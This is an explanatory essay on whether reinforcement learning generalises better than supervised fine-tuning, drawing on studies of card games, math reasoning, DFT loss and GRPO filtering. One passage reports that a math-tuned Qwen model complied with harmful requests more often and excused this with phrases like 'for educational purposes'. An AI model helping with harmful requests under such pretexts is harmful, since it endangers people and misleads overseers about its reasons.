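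Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed accuracy on the text card game during supervised tuning and then applied reinforcement learning. These are the percentages solved under the changed rule:

| Model | Best point in supervised tuning | End of supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

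Reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost performance but did not exceed the early peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores an ability instead of creating one. If so, part of the original gap comes from continuing supervised tuning past its best point.

It's hard to know when to stop training, because loss on held-out games with the training rule kept falling while accuracy under the changed rule got worse. A follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), also reports that training and test loss don't identify the best version of the model. A developer would have to anticipate the kind of change and test for it.

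When a model is tuned on long written-out reasoning, stopping training early can be a mistake. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tuned base models on about 20,000 math problems with reasoning from Qwen3 32B. After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B was much better at math, but it had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. Over eight passes, its scores on several of these other tests dipped and then rose above the base model's.

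They also compared different training data, including Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints:

| Training data for Qwen3 14B | Math (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Math with reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same math, final solutions only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

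The model also got better at code and science, so it did not only memorise a number game. But the gain depends on the base model. Training on Countdown raised the math score of InternLM2.5 20B by less than a point, and the smallest Qwen3 model gained little or nothing even from the math data. The reasoning examples probably help a strong base model use methods it has already learned.

Unwanted behaviour can transfer too. After tuning on math with reasoning, the Qwen model complied with harmful requests more often. In 67 percent of its responses to these requests, it used excuses such as "for educational purposes" to justify helping. The figure was 31 percent after tuning on final solutions only and 6 percent for the base model.

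### Changing the supervised loss

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, kept the data and changed the loss. They begin by rewriting the supervised gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, as if the model had learned from its own answers:

gradient of the loss = −E[ (1 / p(y | x)) · r · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over answers y that the model might write to the prompt x. The reward r is 1 if y is exactly the target response and 0 otherwise. The expression has the form of a reinforcement learning update, apart from the factor 1/p, which is very large when the model assigns a low probability to the target. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and overfitting to this factor.

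Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning or DFT, multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability p for that token, treating the multiplier as a constant. A model calculates probabilities from a raw score for every possible token. Ordinary training pushes up the target token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, and DFT changes this to p(1 − p):

| Probability of the target token | Ordinary push | Push with DFT |
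|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT therefore learns almost nothing from tokens that the model finds very unlikely. Wu and colleagues tuned several models on 100,000 math problems with worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five math tests:

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
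| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

These large gains don't settle the dispute about changed rules, because both the training data and the tests were mathematics. The training data may also have been poor. When Ren and colleagues tuned Qwen3 14B on solutions from a later version of the same collection, its MATH500 score fell from 77.8 to 74.8. Tuning on cleaner solutions to the same problems raised it to 82.4. DFT may help partly by giving little weight to bad tokens, and it would presumably be a poor way to teach facts to which the model assigns low probability.

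### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, suggest that reinforcement learning has an advantage because it skips some of the data. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets the weight

A = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

When right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a question with two right answers out of eight gives each right answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has almost no effect on training. Supervised tuning, by contrast, trains the model on the target answer even when the question is far too hard for it.

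Lu and colleagues removed the questions that a vision-language model got wrong eight times out of eight and ran supervised tuning on the rest. They tested it on images and descriptions unlike those in training, such as artistic pictures of familiar objects. The average accuracies on four such test sets were:

| Model | Starting point | All examples, supervised | All examples, GRPO | Hard examples removed, supervised |
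|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 57.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

(The paper gives 62.10 for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.10.) Filtering more than closed the gap, but the gap had been under 2 points. These models were tuned with LoRA. When Lu and colleagues tuned all the parameters instead, as Chu and colleagues had done, GRPO's lead over ordinary supervised tuning on the artistic pictures grew from 2 or 3 points to between 16 and 18. Supervised tuning on only medium-difficulty examples matched GRPO for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

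### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Lin and colleagues' experiments come closest to an equal comparison, since both methods used one rule and written-out reasoning. On the original changed card rule, supervised tuning scored 86 percent for both models, while reinforcement learning scored 76 percent for Llama and 80 percent for Qwen. With renamed Sokoban moves, neither method was consistently better for Qwen. Most of the gap in the card game therefore seems to come from the data, with written-out reasoning mattering more than the variety of rules. The choice of method matters most when the data is narrow and contains only answers without reasoning, because reinforcement learning then does much less damage than supervised tuning.

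A fair comparison would need to fix several things besides the starting model and the rules in the prompts:

- the form of the answers, with or without reasoning
- the number of different correct solutions the model sees for each question, and who wrote them
- the total computation, including the cost of generating answers
- the way of choosing when to stop, without looking at the changed-rule test

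Reinforcement learning may produce many answers to one question, while a supervised dataset often has only one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised tuning generalised much better when trained on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had used. It generalised equally well when the researchers matched the total number of answers generated, right or wrong. They attribute this to rarer solution methods that appear only in larger datasets.

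Ren and colleagues compared supervised tuning with GRPO, using the same model, questions, batch size and number of updates. Supervised tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. But the supervised model learned from a larger model's solutions, and the total computation differed, so they don't claim that supervised tuning is better in general.

In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still say that supervised tuning may generalise less well. They describe supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the common practice where a reliable reward is available, and say it usually gives the best reported results. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the same order.

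None of these studies trained both methods on a single rule and on many rules while keeping everything else the same. None repeated the navigation test, where the original gap was widest.
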